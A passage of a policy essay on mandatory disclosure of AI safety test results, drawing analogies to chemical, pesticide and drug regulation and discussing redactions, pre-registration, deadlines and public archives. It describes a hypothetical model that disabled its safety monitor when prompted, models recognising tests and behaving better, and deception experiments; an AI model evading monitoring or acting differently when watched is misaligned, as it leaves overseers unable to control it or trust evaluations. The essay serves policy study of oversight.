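| Name and version of the model | Yes | Readers need to know which product the result concerns |
| Planned release date and sales forecast | No | They are not part of the study |
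| Settings and data mix for the last stage of training | No | They correspond to a chemical's process and proportions |
| Wording of harmless office tasks | Yes | It is part of the method |
| Prompt that led the model to disable the monitor, and transcripts of those 20 runs | Unclear | They are part of the method, but someone could use them to repeat the attack |

Readers need the exact prompt to interpret the result. The model's behaviour is less surprising if it was told to finish the task at any cost than if it was only asked for a tidy spreadsheet. But Fernhill's customers use the same model and a similar monitor, so anyone with the prompt could try to disable those customers' monitors. A paraphrase would be safer, but a sceptic couldn't use it to check whether Fernhill had provoked the behaviour. Larkfield's rat study hardly raises this problem, because describing how the rats breathed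 the vapour doesn't make the solvent more dangerous.

Publication could also spoil the test, since later models might encounter the prompt in their training data and learn to recognise the experiment.

Delaying publication would solve part of the problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, with researchers registering a restriction at the time and releasing the material later. Fernhill could let an independent reviewer read the prompt first, then publish it after fixing the weakness. But a weakness can persist from one model to the next, so some prompts might have to stay secret for years.

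The exception for training details also withholds more of the evidence than an exception for manufacturing details does in chemistry. A toxicologist can usually assess liver tumours without knowing how Larkfield makes its solvent, but a reader assessing a model's behaviour may need to know what changed in its training. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. METR read the full text and thought the redactions were justified. However, some of them covered information that was material to METR's own assessment, including how far Anthropic had scaled up its training and how its models differed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared these details with the reviewers, but it did not publish the details.

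### Reasons for each redaction

The EPA's experience suggests that companies make many weak secrecy claims when they don't have to explain them. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets the company redact or summarise results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Under a stricter rule, Fernhill would file the full report with a regulator and explain how a competitor or an attacker could use each passage it withheld from the public.

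Anthropic has tried something close to this voluntarily. It redacted five passages from its public report on Claude Opus 4.6 and gave a reason for each in a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checked the reasons against the full text. Anthropic had marked four passages as intellectual property, but METR found that one of them was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR believed that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm. It still agreed that disclosing the five passages would have harmed the company without telling the public much more about the risk.

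So an outsider can check such reasons one by one, at least when there are only five. But METR could only comment on Anthropic's choices, not overrule them. It also did not review whether the report should have included other information that Anthropic had shared privately. For example, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model would probably have scored lower than reported. The public knows this because METR mentioned it. A rule about redactions would not have revealed it, because no redaction was involved.

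A regulator would need many more staff to check every developer's reports this closely, unless AI did some of the reading. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and used it to check whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a note about the model's own conflict of interest. A regulator could reduce that conflict by using another company's model.

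### Expiry dates and decisions by category

TSCA's ten-year limit on secrecy would be too long for most commercial secrets in AI, because a training recipe from several model generations ago is probably of little use to a rival. A law could let commercial redactions lapse after eighteen months unless the developer justified them again. It could also require the regulator to publish the redacted text once the redactions lapse, which TSCA doesn't. Developers could renew redactions for techniques that stay valuable longer.

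A regulator should periodically review redactions of dangerous information but not let them expire automatically. Useful advice about making a pathogen remains dangerous even after the model that produced it is obsolete.

A regulator could avoid much of this work by making decisions for whole categories of information, as NHTSA does for early-warning data. It could announce that it will always publish the model's name, the number of runs, the success rate and any tests the developer abandoned, and always withhold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and working instructions for weapons. The announcement would also make it harder for a developer to claim later that success rates are confidential under FOIA.

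This approach works less well for prompts and transcripts. Warranty claims are similar from one quarter to the next, but one prompt may ask for a spreadsheet while another contains a method of attack, so someone would still have to read the prompts and transcripts.

### Registering tests in advance

An AI developer could register its tests in advance, as food companies do with EFSA. For each test, it would state the purpose, the model, the number of runs and what result it would consider concerning. It would have to account for every registered test when it released the model.

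*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* calls on companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. Naming the worrying result in advance would help with this. If Fernhill had written that it would delay a release if the model disabled its monitor in more than 1 percent of runs, it could not easily describe a rate of 5 percent as reassuring.

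Registration suits planned tests better than exploratory research. Larkfield would commission a rat study months before it began, but an AI researcher can think of an experiment and finish it the same day. If the law required a notice for every experiment, developers might face the same trouble as the food companies whose applications EFSA rejected over late notices for shelf-life tests. A better law would probably require registration only for tests that a developer will cite in support of a release, and require the developer's software to log all the others automatically. An inspector could compare the log with the published report.

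AI developers run many of their tests themselves, so there may be no outside laboratory whose notice would reveal a test the developer had not reported. That makes the automatic log more important.

### Deadlines when models change within months

The one-year deadline for publishing results in FDAAA 801 would often be too late for AI. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By March 2026, it was reviewing a report on Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.5 had come out in between. If Anthropic had taken a year to publish its test results from the summer of 2025, people could have been using at least two newer versions by the time the results came out.

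Older results matter because developers use them to argue that new models are safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR, which had private information about the changes in training, thought they might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer much reassurance. To judge such an argument, outsiders need the older results and an account of what changed.

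A law could instead tie the deadline to events, requiring developers to publish their results before they release a model or use it widely inside the company, and within thirty days for later tests of a model already in use. Outside reviewers can work fairly quickly. METR (2026), for example, reviewed one version of the Opus 4.6 report dated February 11 and another dated March 3. But METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers who had to finish before release would not have that evidence. Faster publication would also mean more errors, so the law should let developers correct their results openly without treating every correction as a violation.

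### Rivals and a public archive

AI developers have less need than pesticide makers for rules that stop rivals from relying on their published studies. A rival's copy of a weedkiller contains the same active ingredient as the original, so one company's rat study can support both products. Fernhill's results apply only to Fernhill's model, so a rival would have to test its own. US regulators also have no registration system through which they could make the rival pay for using Fernhill's results.

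Rivals could still learn from the design of Fernhill's test, but the public would usually benefit if they did. If a test was expensive to invent, the government could buy a licence that let every developer use it. Disclosing training details is a greater commercial risk, and the exception that lets Fernhill withhold them protects it better than terms of use that a foreign developer could ignore.

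Disclosed studies also need a public archive. To avoid a gap like the one in EPA's ChemView, an AI archive should have a legal duty to publish and its own funding, perhaps from a fee on developers. It would deal with far fewer companies than EPA does. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), twelve leading AI companies published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025. But the files could be enormous, since the transcripts of 400 runs might fill thousands of pages. The archive would need a permanent identifier for each model and a format that software can search.

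It is less certain that anyone would use the archive. EFSA's published food applications attracted few comments. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment (making AI systems' goals compatible with human values). None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but outside checking seems to be uncommon even for published research. The archive could supply the data researchers need to repeat a study, and some of the fee could pay them to do so.

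### Results before and after safeguards

Readers could compare developers much more easily if every report contained the same basic results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should test a model before and after they apply safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers.

Suppose four companies measure how often their models give useful answers to dangerous questions about biology:

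| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Likely meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | The safeguards work, but the model is dangerous if someone removes them |
| B | 3% | 2% | The model has little dangerous ability |
| C | 80% | 60% | The safeguards don't work well |
| D | 3% | 60% | There was probably something wrong with the first test |

If companies reported only the results after safeguards, models A and B would look equally safe, although a thief who stole A would have a much more dangerous model. Reporting only the results before safeguards would make A and C look the same.

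*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article that makes the same proposal, tried this approach on existing models and benchmarks. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, was highly capable and complied with dangerous requests at a high rate. The article describes this as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation. It also recommends testing how well safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. Model A's 2 percent, for example, might apply only to people who don't try to get around the filters.

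These tables would be harder to fill in consistently than the tables of deaths and side effects on ClinicalTrials.gov. Toxicologists have many standard tests, but Bommasani and colleagues found that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* quotes a 2026 international report that described outside assessments as "limited and non-standardised". A low score before safeguards are added may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to find it.

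A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. This possibility was the main reason METR doubted the sensitivity of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because a rat can't recognise a safety study and change how its liver responds.

A law could standardise what companies report before scientists agree on the tests. For each test, companies could report the model version, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the time testers spent and any signs that the model recognised the test. The regulator would need the power to change the required tests, because developers may train their models to do well on any test that stays the same.

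### Disclosure without approval to sell

Pesticide and drug makers need approval to sell their products, so a regulator can hold up an application until the company submits the missing studies. A developer in California can release a model without approval, so an incomplete report may lead to a penalty but doesn't delay the product. The FDA's record on trial results suggests that sponsors won't take the threat of penalties very seriously if the agency rarely imposes them. Requiring approval also gives the government a stronger defense against claims that disclosure takes a company's property, as it did in *Monsanto*.

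This difference makes disclosure harder to enforce, but not impossible. Section 14(b) also covers safety studies of the chemicals that were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, which numbered about 62,000 according to GAO. A legislature could also create some leverage by prohibiting a model's release until the regulator has confirmed that the file is complete, without asking the regulator to decide whether the model is safe.

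That condition would not affect a model that a developer keeps for its own use, so the law would need a separate deadline for such models, such as the day staff first use one for research or programming.

### Would disclosure deter safety research?

If Fernhill has to publish whatever it finds, it may decide not to test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this problem with a model of firms that can pay to learn how risky their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers are somewhat suspicious of its silence, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. When disclosure is compulsory, the firm can't hide a bad result, so testing is worth less to it.

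Suppose a test of Fernhill's model is equally likely to produce a good or a bad result. These are the company's invented profits, in millions of dollars, before the cost of the test:

| | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---:|---:|
| No test | 9 | 10 |
| Good result | 16 | 16 |
| Bad result | 9 (Fernhill keeps quiet) | 6 |
| Average with a test | 12.5 | 11 |
| Gain from testing | 3.5 | 1 |

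If the test costs $2 million, Fernhill will run it only when disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure is better when firms already have the information, but it can lead them to gather less. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* reaches a similar theoretical result for clinical trials.

A figure from chemical regulation seems to support the objection that disclosure laws discourage testing. GAO reported an EPA estimate that only about 15 percent of companies' notices about new chemicals included health or safety test data. Companies had to submit any test data they possessed, and section 14(b) of the Toxic Substances Control Act denied confidentiality to most safety studies, which gave companies a reason not to do the tests.

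TSCA did not require companies to test a new chemical before notifying EPA. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year. Many companies would probably have skipped them even if EPA had promised secrecy. Companies also kept many studies confidential despite section 14(b), so fear of disclosure was probably not the main reason companies skipped tests.

Companies studied many chemicals that were already on the market. *GAO Recommends TSCA Improvements, and a Senate Bill Responds with a Proposal* (Bergeson, 2005) reports the American Chemistry Council's point that EPA had received more than 50,000 studies under section 8(d) rules covering about 1,000 chemicals. Section 14(b) did not stop safety research, though companies might have done more without it.

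Drug trials provide more direct evidence. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined companies' drug projects from 2002 to 2012. After FDAAA passed in 2007, companies became about 5 percent more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones. The effect was larger for diseases in which companies ran most of the trials. A change in journals' rules had already led academic researchers to disclose more about their trials, so the law added less information where they ran many of them. This pattern makes it more likely that the law caused the change.

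The researchers attribute the effect mainly to companies learning from their rivals' failures. They also found that serious adverse events became less frequent for drugs from the companies most affected. Fewer projects can mean fewer useful drugs, but some of the abandoned projects would probably have failed anyway.

*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues) studies the 2017 rule that clarified and extended the reporting duty. The share of unsuccessful Phase 2 trials with reported results rose from 60 to 75 percent, but the median time to complete a Phase 2 trial also rose, from about 700 days to about 900. Something other than the rule may have slowed trials after 2017. But companies also became less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported, which suggests they were waiting for rivals' results.

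AI developers might also wait for someone else to pay for an expensive test. They would have less reason to wait if results from one model revealed little about another, and they need some tests to make their own products work. Learning from a rival's failure would often be useful too. If Fernhill published evidence that a training method had made its model deceptive, other developers could avoid that method.

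However, neither study of drug trials measures whether companies avoid research that might embarrass them. A drug company has to run trials to get approval, while Fernhill can skip its deception experiment. Disclosure laws could therefore deter safety research more in AI than in medicine.

Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to run the tests. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that compulsory disclosure would not reduce research if the government could perfectly regulate what firms investigate, but regulators don't know enough to do this. For example, US rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A law could make Fernhill run a standard test for deception, but the regulator might never think of the experiment in which the model switched off its monitor.

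The power to require tests also has to be easy enough for a regulator to use. Before EPA could require tests of a chemical, it had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that it was produced in large quantities and exposure to it was substantial. By 2005, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 older chemicals, according to GAO. An AI law could avoid this difficulty by requiring basic tests of every frontier model and letting the regulator add others without first showing that a model may be dangerous.

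For research beyond the required tests, the law could reduce the harm to companies that find bad results. Fernhill could report its discovery to the regulator in confidence and have ninety days to fix the problem before publication. The law could also impose a fine for hiding the finding, but not for the finding itself.

Possible lawsuits give developers another reason to test. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if most of an industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached this standard, although tugs commonly lacked one. A receiver would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that skipped a cheap test for deception could face a similar argument after an accident.
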